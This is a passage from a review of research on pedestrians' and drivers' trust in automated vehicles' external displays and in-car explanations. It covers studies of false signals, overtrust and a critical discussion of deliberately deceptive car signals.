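There is less evidence on children. *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles* (Bonneviot, Coeugnet and Brangier, 2023) cites earlier work suggesting that children need signals that refer to something they already know. The test of 227 messages excluded anyone under 18, so its results cannot show whether children would understand a message such as "YIELDING".

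Responses also vary with language and local habits. Spanish speakers in that test found Spanish messages more compelling than English ones. In a 2020 study by Lanzer and colleagues, cited by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, polite wording made Chinese participants more likely to comply, but not German ones. People may also expect different things of the same car before it displays any message. Carmona, Guindel and colleagues (2021) write in *eHMI* that German drivers are very willing to give way where pedestrians have priority, while pedestrians in China prefer to wait until a vehicle has stopped because they do not trust it to stop.

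### Trust in an imagined crossing

Carmona and colleagues point out that surveys ask people to imagine a future full of driverless cars, which most of them have never encountered. A written scenario also leaves people to imagine how the car moves, while a film shows them. The Dresden researchers were able to use a film to show a car failing to yield and then see what happened to trust.

In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems*, Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi (2025) gave 153 people written scenarios. Participants imagined crossing in front of a fully driverless car, first without a display and then with one that combined text, a pedestrian symbol, a speedometer, an "automated vehicle" label and a loudspeaker. With the display, 75% said they trusted the car more, 20% trusted it less and 5% felt the same. The car's intention was easier to understand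 for 84% and harder for 12%. The survey does not establish why some people trusted the car less, but many participants commented that the display was cluttered.

The number of people who said they would cross immediately, before the car had slowed down, rose from one with the plain car to 13 with the display. Whether this is overtrust depends on how often the display is right, which the scenario didn't specify. Everyone also answered about the plain car first and the display second, after reading an introduction to what such displays are for. This may have encouraged them to report an improvement.

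Bonneviot and colleagues' French survey of 731 people, from December 2021, used the same fixed order, with the plain car first. Participants then saw short videos, made from still images, of three systems: bands of LEDs on the car, an animated driver on its windscreen, and a row of connected poles along the road. Average trust that the car would stop was 3.36 out of 6 without any of these, 3.88 with the LEDs, 4.00 with the animated driver and 4.05 with the poles. A narrator explained the systems, so the survey measured how people felt about signals they had just had explained to them, not whether they could work out the meaning themselves.

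When people rated each system separately, they trusted the animated driver slightly more than the LEDs, but when they had to rank all three for trust, it most often came last.

The researchers also showed a dangerous situation, in which a second car overtakes the one that has stopped and the system flashes a red warning. On a scale from 1 to 6, with a midpoint of 3.5, average willingness to cross was between 3.35 and 3.49, depending on the system. Bonneviot and colleagues conclude that people would on average cross despite the warning, and take this as a sign of overtrust. All three averages are just below the midpoint, however, though still surprisingly high for a flashing red warning.

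The average trust rating in this situation, about 4, is even harder to interpret. Participants rated whether the warning would give them "a general feeling of trust when crossing", so someone might give a high score because they felt safe to walk out or because they were glad the system had warned them to stay where they were.

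## Simulator experiments with truthful signals to people outside the car

A virtual reality headset puts people on the kerb as a car approaches, so researchers can record when they cross and how much they say they trust the car. In most of these experiments the car's display is truthful, meaning it signals a stop only when the car is going to stop. Colley and colleagues ran what they describe as the first such experiment to compare pedestrians, cyclists and drivers of ordinary cars, with the same 40 people taking all three roles.

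### One light band for three roles

As pedestrians, participants had to cross a two-lane road. Equal numbers of automated and ordinary cars passed in the near lane, and after 18 seconds the next automated car stopped to let them cross. The far lane had only ordinary cars, which never stopped. As cyclists, they rode straight on at a junction where automated cars were turning right across their path. As drivers, they wanted to turn left at a crossroads without signs. They met an ordinary car and an automated car there, and under German priority rules all three had to wait for one another.

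Participants encountered the automated cars with and without a cyan light band, at three levels of distraction. Sometimes nobody else was nearby, sometimes people stood at the roadside, and sometimes someone crossed the participant's path. For example, a cyclist rode across in front of pedestrians. There were 18 scenarios, each lasting 20 to 30 seconds, and after each one participants answered questions about trust, understanding, safety and mental demand.

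The light raised average trust from 2.97 to 3.72 out of 5. It also raised the cars' average score for understandability, which covers statements such as "The system state was always clear to me", from 3.11 to 3.93. Mental demand fell from 10.24 to 7.81 on a 20-point scale, and perceived safety rose from 0.64 to 1.62 on a scale from −3 to +3.

Pedestrians trusted the cars most (3.53), followed by drivers (3.29) and cyclists (3.21). The slow brakes on the simulator's bicycle may have lowered the cyclists' score. The light's effect on trust did not differ significantly between roles or levels of distraction, so Colley and colleagues conclude that one design could serve everyone. With 40 participants, though, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

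### How large the effect on trust is

Colley and colleagues report two effect sizes for trust. Partial eta squared compares the variation in ratings that goes with the light to the variation left over, after setting aside some people's habit of giving higher ratings than others. It follows from the test statistic, which was F = 40.96 with 1 and 39 degrees of freedom:

40.96 / (40.96 + 39) ≈ 0.51

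This means that the light changed ratings fairly consistently from one person to the next, not that it accounts for half of all the differences in trust. The figure for understandability was 0.55.

The rank-biserial correlation was 0.41 for trust and 0.45 for understandability. For trust, this means that a randomly chosen rating from the scenarios with the light would be higher than one from those without it about 70% of the time and lower about 30% of the time, counting ties as half each. The correlation is the difference between those two shares. These are large effects for a band of light, but the ratings with and without it still overlap a great deal.

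The light's timing makes the rise in trust harder to explain. According to a caption in the paper, the band blinked only after the car had fully stopped, and one participant complained that the cars "always showed their intentions very late". A light that comes on that late should do little to reduce uncertainty. People might have taken it as a sign that the car would stay stopped, or they might simply have found it reassuring.

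### Whether people cross sooner

Drivers entered the junction after an average of 13.79 seconds with the light, instead of 15.05 without it. Cyclists took longer with the light, 20.24 seconds instead of 18.84. At two of the three levels of distraction, cyclists also spent more of their time looking at the automated cars when the light was fitted, which may explain the delay.

The light made no significant difference to when pedestrians entered the street, but this measure is strange. At two of the three levels of distraction, they entered after 13 to 14 seconds on average, before any car was due to stop for them. The whole scenario took about 28 seconds, so some of them probably stepped off the kerb and waited. The light could not have made them enter sooner, because it had not come on yet.

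Other experiments have found that displays can speed up pedestrians. *Designing Safer Pedestrian Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports one such experiment. Its 41 participants watched an ordinary car pass with an automated car behind it, and pressed a button if they would cross between the two. A steady light meant the automated car would yield, and a flashing light meant it would not. The researchers explained both signals beforehand and switched the light off in half the trials.

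Participants started crossing sooner when the car signalled that it would yield, and crossed less often when it signalled that it would not. The yielding light had the most effect when the car was between 25 and 15 metres away and already braking.

The light started flashing when the car was 35 metres from the pedestrian. With a three-second gap between the cars, an automated car travelling at 35 km/h was about 29 metres away when the gap opened, so its light was already flashing. At 50 km/h it was about 42 metres away and its light was still off. This accidentally allowed a comparison between gaps that opened with the light on and with it off. The flashing light kept people on the kerb at 35 and 40 km/h but made a negligible difference at 45 and 50 km/h, so people were responding to the light itself. Switching on a display at a fixed distance is also flawed because faster cars, which are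 more dangerous, give less warning.

A display may have no effect if people don't know what it means. *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024) tested unexplained signals on 30 people in virtual reality. Most pedestrians crossed either while the car was far away or once it had nearly stopped. When the car was yielding, 21% of crossings began between those two points, and a pulsing light band didn't change that share. Flashing the headlights, which British drivers commonly do to give way, raised it to 34%.

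Displays can also change how people respond to braking. In *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence*, 23 people watched simulated videos and swiped up or down on a tablet to show how willing they were to cross. Harsher braking made them less willing, and a text display reduced this effect. This is not necessarily an improvement, because a car may brake harshly when it has noticed the pedestrian late, and hesitation is then sensible.

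### Whether people cross more safely

Crossing sooner saves time, but it is safer only if people choose the right cars to cross in front of. *Designing Safer Pedestrian Interactions* used typical walking speeds to calculate whether each participant would have been hit by a car that did not yield. It found few collisions, and the light made no significant difference to the collision rate or to the safety margin, which is the time between a person clearing the car's path and the car arriving.

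The collision rate was the number of collisions per crossing. Because the flashing light led some people not to cross, it could still reduce the number of collisions per approaching car. There is no evidence that it made crossing safer for those who crossed anyway.

Lee and colleagues found that 11 of the 14 collisions in their experiment happened when the car flashed its headlights while slowing for traffic lights further on, so the familiar signal was misleading.

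People's feelings of safety can also improve more than their actual safety. *External communication of automated shuttles* (2022) reports this pattern across three European research projects and attributes it partly to the situations already being fairly safe, which left few collisions for a display to prevent.

### Cars from two directions

Research on external displays began with one pedestrian and one car. *Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) describes a growing effort to test the displays in busier traffic. In *Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles* (2026), Wilbrink and Oehl at the German Aerospace Center had automated cars approach 40 participants from the left and right at once. The street was a shared space, where cars and pedestrians have equal rights. Sometimes both cars yielded, sometimes only one did,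 and sometimes neither did.

The cars had no display, a light band that pulsed when they were yielding, a simulated augmented reality display, or both. The augmented reality display imitated smart glasses, drawing each car's path on the road and a white line where it would stop. Participants watched short demonstrations of the displays beforehand.

When both cars yielded, participants started to cross after 13.9 seconds without a display, 12.7 with the light band and 11.5 with the glasses. The speeds and distances in the paper imply that the cars stopped after about 12.8 seconds. Without a display, people waited about a second after the cars had stopped. The light band mainly removed this wait, as people set off at about the moment the cars stopped. With the glasses, they set off while the cars were still moving at walking pace, acting on a prediction that the cars would stop.

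The glasses reduced mental workload in every situation, while the light band reduced it only when both cars yielded. A light band does not show where a car will stop or whom it is stopping for. Wilbrink and Oehl point out that pedestrians may think a yielding signal is meant for them when the car is responding to someone else nearby.

Participants did not rate their trust, but they did rate how safe they felt on a scale from 1 to 7:

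| Display | Neither car yields | Both cars yield | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.45 | 4.40 | −0.05 |
| Light band | 4.80 | 5.25 | 0.45 |
| Glasses | 5.48 | 6.05 | 0.57 |
| Light band and glasses | 5.75 | 6.48 | 0.73 |

The displays made people feel safer even when neither car was going to stop. This might be reasonable, since a display that shows a car will keep driving helps people wait for it to pass. But it also means that much of the improvement did not depend on whether the cars yielded.

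The last column is more encouraging. Without a display, people felt no safer when both cars yielded than when neither did. With displays, they felt safer when both yielded, as they should if their trust has good resolution. This pattern is only suggestive, because the effect of the displays did not vary significantly with what the cars did.

### True signals that mislead

A truthful signal from one car can mislead someone about another car. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, tested this with 45 people and two lanes of automated cars. In each scenario, the cars in one lane yielded and those in the other did not. Some cars displayed an instruction to the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"), some displayed what the car was doing ("Braking" or "Driving"), and some displayed no text.

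Without any displays, people waited an average of 11.7 seconds before crossing. When only the near lane had displays, they waited 7.6 seconds if the displays showed "Walk" or "Stop" and 8.9 seconds if they showed "Braking" or "Driving". Displays in the far lane alone also shortened the wait, to a little over nine seconds. But when both lanes had displays, people waited between 13.4 and 15.0 seconds, longer than with none.

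Ye and colleagues interpret the longer wait as a sign of mental load. Waiting longer could equally be good judgement, since the cars in one lane signalled people to go and those in the other signalled them not to. The shorter waits are more worrying, because one lane of cars was always driving on.

The researchers counted people as misled if they waited for an unusually short time and barely looked at the cars that were not yielding. This happened mainly when cars in the far lane signalled that they were yielding, and more often with messages addressed to the pedestrian. "Walk" was true for the far lane, but people had to cross the near lane first. The count is approximate, because someone who crosses quickly after a brief glance may just be good at judging traffic.

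One proposed remedy is to link the cars' displays so that they give pedestrians a single message. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) tested this with 32 people in virtual reality.

### Streets where only some cars have displays

For years to come, cars with displays will share the road with cars that have none. In *Neuroergonomic evaluation of risk-warning eHMI penetration rates in vehicle platoons*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed 24 people videos of lines of cars in which none, half or all had a display. The display showed how risky it was to cross, based on how soon the car would arrive. Participants chose which gaps to cross in, and the researchers estimated their spare attention from their brain responses to a side task.

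When every car had a display, people's willingness to cross rose more steeply with the size of the gap than when no car had one, so they were better at telling long gaps from short ones. Their mental workload did not change significantly. When only half of the cars had displays, workload was higher and awareness of the situation lower than when all of them did. People also crossed less often in front of the cars with displays.

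This is a problem for anyone introducing displays gradually, because the benefits found when every car has one may not appear until most cars do. However, Colley and colleagues found that their light raised trust on a street where half of the cars in the near lane were ordinary, though they did not compare this with a street where every car had the light.

### Drivers of other cars

Drivers need different information than pedestrians do, particularly when a car in front blocks their view. *How to Design the eHMI of AVs for Urgent Warning* reports a test from November 2021 in which 31 people watched a driving scene and used a slider to show how willing they were to stop. An automated car's display came on four seconds before a hidden pedestrian appeared, enough time for a car at 50 km/h to travel about 56 metres. Without the display, people reacted only after they could see the pedestrian,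 and with it they reacted sooner.

The case for a display is stronger here than it is for a light on a car that is visibly stopping, because the drivers had no other way to know about the pedestrian. They also could not check the warning, so its value would depend heavily on how often it was right.

At intersections, drivers of ordinary cars reported more trust and were more aware of the situation when an automated car shared information with them. *Investigating HMIs to Foster Communications between Conventional Vehicles and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) found no significant difference in trust or awareness between an external display and one inside a vehicle.

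How an automated car brakes may matter as much to the drivers behind it as any display. Wilbrink and Oehl cite a 2023 study by Hub and colleagues in which following drivers found gentle braking more understandable and predictable than hard braking.

### No pooled estimate

No meta-analysis from 2024 to 2026 appears to combine the effects of external displays on trust or crossing time. Crossing times would be hard to combine because Wilbrink and Oehl timed people from the start of the trial, while Lee and colleagues timed them from when the first car had passed.

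*External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces* (Brill, Payre and colleagues, 2023) found no consensus on how to measure trust, and researchers use several different questionnaires.

Dividing each rise in perceived safety by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread, allows a rough comparison between two of the experiments. The light band raised perceived safety by about 0.7 standard deviations in Colley and colleagues' experiment, and by about the same amount in Wilbrink and Oehl's when both cars yielded. Two studies of mostly young people in Germany are a weak basis for a general figure, but their agreement is some reason to think the effect is real.

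### Whether higher ratings mean better trust

People in these experiments often know what the display means before they see it. Colley and colleagues write that they did not explain their light, because they wanted to find out whether it was intuitive. However, in the introductory text in their appendix, they told participants that the strip "will blink as soon as the vehicle intends to let you cross". Their results therefore show how people respond to a light whose meaning they already know. Explaining a display may be good practice, as *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021) argues, but most people who meet a driverless car on the street will not have had its display explained to them.

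Before the scenarios without the light, another text told participants that the cars would not communicate through an additional display. Each participant rated nine scenarios with the light and nine without it, and knew each time which kind was next. Some may have guessed that the researchers expected the light to help and given it higher ratings for that reason. This could inflate the difference in trust, but it would not so easily explain why drivers entered the junction sooner with the light.

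Many studies also rely on one question about trust after each trial. *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (Lau, Jipp and Oehl, 2022), a video study, used the question "How much would you trust the vehicle to stop for you?", which is more specific than Colley and colleagues' "I trust the system". Brill and colleagues warn that people may be thinking of a future version of the car when they answer.

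Experiments that include both yielding and non-yielding cars are more useful because researchers can see whether people tell them apart. With the flashing and steady lights in *Designing Safer Pedestrian Interactions*, people held back from cars that were going to drive on and set off sooner in front of those that were going to stop. Yang and colleagues' displays also helped people tell safer gaps from riskier ones. Both findings are better evidence of how accurately people rely on the signals than a rise of 0.75 on a five-point trust scale.

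When a display is truthful, researchers cannot tell whether people who decide correctly also checked that the car was braking or looked only at the light. Kaleefathullah and colleagues designed their 2020 experiment to distinguish these two behaviors. At first, the light came on in 75% of the trials in which the car yielded and in none of the trials in which it didn't, so people had good reason to rely on it before it gave a false signal.

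## Experiments with false signals to people outside the car

In 2020, Kaleefathullah and colleagues let people learn that a light reliably meant a car would stop, then switched it on for a car that did not stop. Sixty students and university employees, aged 18 to 35, took part in the Leeds simulator. In each trial, a car came round a blind corner at 48 km/h, and the participant either crossed in front of it or waited.

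The 50 trials consisted of four blocks of 12 and two failures, one after the third block and one after the fourth. In each block the car yielded eight times, six times with its light band pulsing and twice with it off, and drove past four times with it off. Before the first failure, on trial 37, participants had seen the light 18 times in the main experiment, and the car had yielded every time. For half of the participants the light came on one second before the car began to brake, and for the other half one second after.

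In the failure trials, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept its speed and reached the participant less than three seconds later. The researchers considered it unrealistic to walk repeatedly in front of cars that were not stopping, so they left out seven people who had done this. At the first failure, 19 of the other 53 participants (35%, according to the abstract) were on the road when the car passed. Only five were on the road at the second failure, on trial 50.

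The car would have missed some of the 19 participants on the road. If it was driving down the middle of the lane, it left about 1.1 metres of road on either side, and some participants stepped back when they saw it wasn't slowing. Lee and colleagues later described the result as about 30% of participants colliding with the car, but the 35% counts everyone on the road, including those the car would have missed.

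In the failure trials, average trust ranged from 1.6 to 2.4 out of 10 across groups and trials, and average perceived risk ranged from 7.8 to 8.9. People also felt they understood the car considerably less.

### What the 35% shows

In 12 earlier trials, the car drove past at the same speed with its light off, and only four of the 53 people were ever on the road as it passed. The car moved the same way in both cases, so the light must explain nearly all of the difference in how many people stepped out.

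It is harder to say whether these people trusted the light too much. There is a good case for calling their behaviour misuse, as Kaleefathullah and colleagues do. The instructions told participants to base their decision to cross on whether the car was yielding, and they could see its motion. Those who ended up on the road had started walking as soon as the light came on, without waiting to see whether the car was slowing. Nearly two-thirds of the participants avoided this mistake.

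But the consent form also told participants that a lit display meant the car was yielding, and a practice trial and 18 more trials had confirmed this. The researchers had made the display brighter because some people in pilot tests overlooked it. Half of the participants had also learned to expect the display to light up before the car started braking, so a lit display on a car that was not yet slowing looked normal to them. People rely on pedestrian signals in much the same way. Someone who always waits for the car to brake gets little benefit from an early signal.

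Participants had reason to rely on the light that much mostly because the researchers had told them what it meant, and it seems reasonable for participants to have believed them. Experience alone was not enough, because a light that was wrong 15% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of being right 18 times in a row. Manufacturers might make similar statements to the public, with similar results.

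The 35% figure is therefore good evidence that a conspicuous light can outweigh a car's motion when people have learned what the light means. It does not reliably predict how many pedestrians would step out on a real street, where few have been told what the light means, some would not notice it, and a mistake could kill them.

### Two smaller studies of faulty displays

Holländer and colleagues staged a similar failure in 2019, and nobody stepped out. In their virtual street, a car approached at 30 km/h showing a green walking figure if it was going to stop and a yellow hand if it wasn't. The researchers explained both symbols and put a banknote in the middle of the road to encourage people to cross. Nine of the 18 participants saw a correct display in all 12 trials. The other nine saw a wrong one in the ninth trial, either the hand on a car that stopped or the green figure on a car that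 drove on.

All nine waited. Those who saw the hand obeyed it even though the car had stopped for them, while those who saw the green figure presumably noticed that the car was not slowing. But only four or five people can have seen the green figure, which was the dangerous version. If each had been as likely to step out as the participants in Leeds, there would still have been an 11% to 17% chance that none did, so the two results are compatible.

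Participants rated their trust in the display and their confidence in the car separately. Both ratings dropped in the ninth trial and recovered in the tenth, so the display's error seems to have lowered their confidence in the whole car. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had low functional specificity.

The paper also reports that the two groups' ratings differed significantly over all 12 trials, and treats this as an effect of the malfunction. But the group that saw the malfunction gave higher average ratings, both for confidence in the car (4.01 out of 5, against 3.56) and for feeling safe (4.31 against 3.88). The evidence that the malfunction lowered ratings is the dip in the ninth trial, which comes from only nine people. Seven of them later answered that the car had behaved as they expected.

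Hensch and colleagues tested repeated failures in 2022 with 19 people aged 23 to 38 and 17 aged 65 to 77. Participants watched the car park films and imagined walking across an empty parking space ahead of the car. A steady light meant the car was driving itself, and a sweeping light meant it would let them cross. The light was right in the first 18 trials and wrong in six of the next 18.

On a seven-point scale, average trust in the light was 4.75 at the start, 5.32 after the correct trials and 4.04 after the errors. Older participants trusted it more than younger ones (5.17 against 4.29 on average). Hensch and colleagues see signs of over-reliance among the older group. The trust ratings only weakly support this, because older people gave higher ratings throughout and the drop in trust after the errors did not differ significantly between the groups. Older people's ratings of the light's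 usefulness did fall less than younger people's. The researchers analysed ratings, not crossing decisions, so the study cannot show whether older people would have walked in front of the car more often.

The dangerous error in this study was also a missing signal rather than a false one. The car turned into the parking space while showing only the steady light. When the sweeping light came on by mistake, the car drove harmlessly past. Trust may therefore have dropped more because people were alarmed by a car that turned without warning than because they doubted a light that signaled them to cross.

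### When the light and the motion disagree

In 2022, *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* tested a false light on 149 people online. They watched videos of a small car and a bus approaching at 30 km/h. A steady light meant that the vehicle was driving itself, and a pulsing light meant that it was going to yield. In some videos the light pulsed but the vehicle drove on. These were the average ratings of willingness to cross in front of the small car, on a scale from 1 to 7:

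| What the car does | No light | Steady light | Pulsing light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields | 3.96 | 4.17 | 5.75 |
| Drives on | 1.89 | 2.22 | 3.55 |

Compared with no light, the pulsing light raised willingness to cross by 1.79 points when it was true and by 1.66 when it was false. The results for the bus were similar. The researchers found no significant evidence that the light's effect on willingness or trust depended on what the vehicle did. People paid attention to the vehicle's motion, but they did not discount the light when the two disagreed, and seem to have added the effects of the two signals together.

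The false light also made people feel safer. When the car drove on, they rated how safe they felt at an average of 2.37 out of 7 with no light and 3.58 with the pulsing light. Those who said the false light had helped them decide were much more willing to cross (a correlation of 0.81 for the small car).

Each video stopped when the vehicle was still 11 metres away, so participants never saw the outcome and had nothing to lose by being wrong. The paper also cites a 2020 study by Dey and colleagues that found the opposite. In that study, people relied mainly on the car's motion when the display contradicted it.

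### How quickly trust recovers

In Leeds, trust partly recovered in the first trials after the failure. Among people used to the early light, trust and comprehension were lower in the block after the failure than in the block before it, and perceived risk was higher. Among those used to the late light, these changes were not statistically significant. Both groups, however, waited longer before stepping into the road.

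In *Calibrating Pedestrians' Trust in Automated Vehicles* (2021), Faas, Kraus and colleagues examined whether a display of the car's intention helps people calibrate their trust and cross safely. According to Hensch and colleagues, Faas and colleagues found that a single malfunction lowered trust only temporarily, and concluded that trust in a display keeps changing with experience. The temporary drop shows that people respond to faults, but not that their trust returns to the right level, which depends on how often the display fails.

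One failure in 19 signals suggests a failure rate of about 5%, although so few signals give only a rough estimate. That rate is far too high for stepping in front of a car at 48 km/h relying on the light alone, so a quick return to high trust looks unwise. Yet the number of people on the road fell from 19 at the first failure to five at the second. Many participants seem to have kept trusting the light while also checking that the car was slowing, which is probably the best response to a display that is usually right.

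It is uncertain how long this caution lasts, because the second failure came only 13 trials after the first. Holländer and colleagues cite earlier work by Itoh and colleagues on automation in general, where trust recovered quickly after single malfunctions. People who experienced more of these isolated faults also appeared to become less sensitive to them.

### A true signal meant for someone else

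A display can mislead a pedestrian even when it works correctly. Suppose a car's light comes on because the car is stopping for a man 30 metres beyond the crossing where a woman is waiting. If she thinks the signal is for her, she may step out in front of a car that is going to drive past her. Kaleefathullah and colleagues give this as a realistic equivalent of their failure trials. This mistake may be harder to detect than the failure they staged, because the car really is slowing down.

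In Lee and colleagues' 2024 experiment, the car began to brake at the same moment whether it was yielding to the participant or joining a queue at traffic lights 34 metres further on. Any signal came on when the braking began. The car yielded in 80% of trials, and braked harder when it did, at 2.43 m/s² instead of 1.52 m/s².

People could partly tell whether a car was yielding to them or slowing for the traffic lights. Without a signal, they crossed at intermediate distances in 11% of trials when the car was slowing for the lights, about half the share for a yielding car. Flashing the headlights, a familiar signal, raised the 11% to 17%. The proportional increase was similar for yielding cars, so the signal encouraged people to cross whether or not the car was going to stop for them.

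The 11 collisions with flashing headlights happened in 174 trials in which the car was slowing for the traffic lights. There were two collisions in the same number of trials with no signal, and one in the same number with the light band. Only five people were involved in these collisions, so the average understates the risk for a small group. Nine of the 11 headlight collisions happened the first or second time the signal misled people within a block of trials, which suggests that they learned to be careful.

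The light band in this experiment misled almost nobody, although a light band had misled a third of the participants in Leeds. The Leeds light was brighter, and the researchers there had explained it to participants, which Lee and colleagues had not done. Lee and colleagues conclude that people follow a signal once they know what it means, through instruction or long experience. Making a display easier to understand may therefore make it more dangerous when it is wrong or meant for someone else.

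Experience can also teach people to ignore signals. Lee and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sheppard and colleagues that compared drivers in Britain with drivers in Malaysia, where turn indicators are less reliable. The Malaysian drivers paid more attention to how other cars were moving, while the British drivers relied heavily on the indicators.

### Later signals and signals tied to braking

One possible remedy is to delay the signal until the car has begun to slow, so that people get used to seeing both together. This did not reduce misuse in the experiment by Kaleefathullah and colleagues, although they had expected it to. At the first failure, 9 of the 25 people who were used to the late signal were on the road, compared with 10 of the 28 who were used to the early signal. At the second failure, five people from the late-signal group were on the road and none from the early-signal group.

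The researchers suggest that people used to the early light could wait to check for braking and still cross early, while those used to the late light had less time to check. This explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result and say the finding needs replication.

Another limitation is that in the failure trials the light came on when the car was 38 metres away for everyone. The stated speeds and braking rates imply that the early light normally came on at 46 or 56 metres, and the late one at about 21 or 31 metres. The experiment therefore tested the habits people had formed with each kind of light, rather than how they would respond to a false light at its usual distance.

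A stricter version of this remedy would connect the light to the brakes, so that it could come on only when the car was slowing. This would rule out the failure in the Leeds experiment, where the car never braked. But a pedestrian could still see the light on a car braking for someone else and take it as a promise to stop for her.

Kaleefathullah and colleagues also mention automatic emergency braking as a safeguard. Unlike the other remedies, it does not require the pedestrian to doubt the light. Its benefit would depend on how early the car can predict that someone is about to step out.

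### Training and fewer signals

Both Holländer and colleagues and Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching pedestrians about the limits of displays, but neither experiment tested any teaching. Kaleefathullah and colleagues would teach people that a display's message may be meant for someone else. The results in Leeds suggest that experiencing a failure can teach people effectively, and a simulator could provide that experience safely. It is unknown whether a leaflet or a short video would have the same effect.

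Another approach is to signal less often. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, proposed a display that estimates what the pedestrian intends to do. The car shows a message only if its plans and the pedestrian's seem to conflict, for example when both are hesitating or both are about to go.

In *TransCAVE-E*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this display in virtual reality with 32 people. They compared it with no display and with one that came on whenever the car was within 25 metres. The selective display made pedestrians' decisions about 13% more efficient. It also produced 40% fewer messages when the car was not yielding, without making the encounters less safe overall.

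Sending fewer messages should give people fewer chances to misread one. However, the test did not include false messages, and the system can be wrong about what a pedestrian intends. Selective signalling also makes an unlit display less useful as a warning, because it might only mean that the software has detected no conflict.

*Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* cites 2020 work by Colley and colleagues suggesting that pedestrians may hesitate to trust displays linked across several cars, because the idea is new and they think of each vehicle as independent.

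### Well-meant deception

All of these remedies are meant for false signals sent by mistake. In *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, Liu, Sun and Tian (2025) ask whether a car should ever send one on purpose. They define benevolent deception as deliberately giving someone a false belief, mainly to benefit that person or both sides.

In their example, a driver wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming driverless car. The car intends to go first but signals that it will yield. If the driver decides to wait anyway, she will brake harder than she otherwise would, because she expects the car to slow down and reach the junction later. This leaves more time between the two vehicles. A car that intends to yield can also falsely signal that it is going first. If the driver still decides to go, she will accelerate harder and clear the junction sooner.

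Liu and colleagues analysed this as a signalling game, a model in which one player sends a message that may be false and the other decides how to respond. They fitted the model to records of real left turns and applied it to 484 encounters. In 40 of them (8.3%), it predicted that a false message would produce the intended result and a larger safety margin.

The risk is in the other encounters, where the driver would respond differently. If the car falsely signals that it will yield and the driver accepts, she turns in front of a car that is not stopping, much as participants in Leeds did on foot. Liu and colleagues say that cars must avoid such failed deceptions. But their model predicted real drivers' actions correctly only 83.3% of the time, and it assumes that drivers believe every message.

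They then tested the idea on 24 drivers in virtual reality, measuring the time gap between one vehicle leaving the point where the two vehicles' paths crossed and the other reaching it. Among the 12 drivers who did not know that messages might be false, the gap averaged 2.80 seconds without a display, 3.27 with a truthful display and 3.40 with one that sometimes deceived, so the truthful display alone achieved most of the improvement.

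The researchers point out that six of these drivers had a larger gap with the deceptive display (3.59 seconds) than with the truthful one (2.92 seconds). The overall averages imply that the other six had a smaller gap with the deceptive display, about 3.2 seconds compared with about 3.6. This is weak evidence that deception makes drivers safer.

The other 12 drivers knew in advance that the display might give false information. Their trust in the truthful display averaged 5.17 out of 10, compared with 8.25 among the drivers who did not know. With the truthful display, they left a larger gap than the uninformed drivers did, but the two vehicles took longer to get through the junction than with no display. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a warning about false signals. It suggests that a warning can make people more careful but also remove much of the benefit of a display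 that is always right.

Liu and colleagues note that supporters can argue that deception is acceptable if it makes everyone involved safer, while opponents reply that it undermines transparency and, in the long run, public trust. The uninformed drivers trusted the deceptive display almost as much as the truthful one (8.08 against 8.25), so they probably did not notice the deception. But a manufacturer could hardly keep such a policy secret for long. Once drivers knew about it, they might doubt every message, including those in the 444 encounters where deception had no benefit according to the model.

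## Simulator studies of explanations to people inside the car

In-vehicle explanations differ in what they tell the passenger and when. Suppose a car brakes sharply because a van has stopped in its lane, then changes lanes to get past. The car could explain this in several ways:

| Form | What the passenger might hear |
|---|---|
| Action | "Braking." |
| Reason | "Van stopped ahead." |
| Action and reason | "Braking because a van has stopped ahead." |
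| Next action | "Changing lanes to pass the van." |
| Explanation afterwards | "Van had stopped ahead, changed lanes." |
| Request for approval | "Van stopped ahead, change lanes?" |
| Reason with reassurance | "A van has stopped ahead, so I'm slowing down. We have plenty of room." |

The message "Braking" tells the passenger the least, because she will feel the brakes a moment later. If the car is braking for a van, the reason is new to her only if she hasn't seen the van, which is likely if she was reading. A message about the car's next action tells her something she can't be sure of even if she was watching the road.

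Researchers have compared many of these forms in driving simulators and with videos, mostly using true explanations and a car that drives competently.

### What the car is doing and why

In *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), 64 students drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator built from part of a Ford Mustang. The students did the driving, but the car braked by itself in emergencies, such as when a jaywalker appeared. Just before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing.

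Afterwards, the students rated how well the words "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable" described the car. The ratings, which appear to be totals out of 40, averaged 24.32 among students who had heard the reason and 21.35 among those who had not. Koo and colleagues treat these ratings as a measure of trust, although a car can seem dominant without seeming trustworthy.

Drivers felt best when they heard only the reason for the car's action and worst when they heard both the action and the reason. However, those who heard both drove most safely, straying over the edge of the road 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 times for those who heard only the action ("Car is braking").

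Koo and colleagues think the combined message gave drivers too much to take in during an emergency, which made them anxious, but also told them enough to stay in control of the car. Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" may have assumed the car was handling the situation and paid less attention to steering, which was still their job. Both explanations are reasonable, but the researchers came up with them after seeing the results. They had expected drivers to like the combined message.

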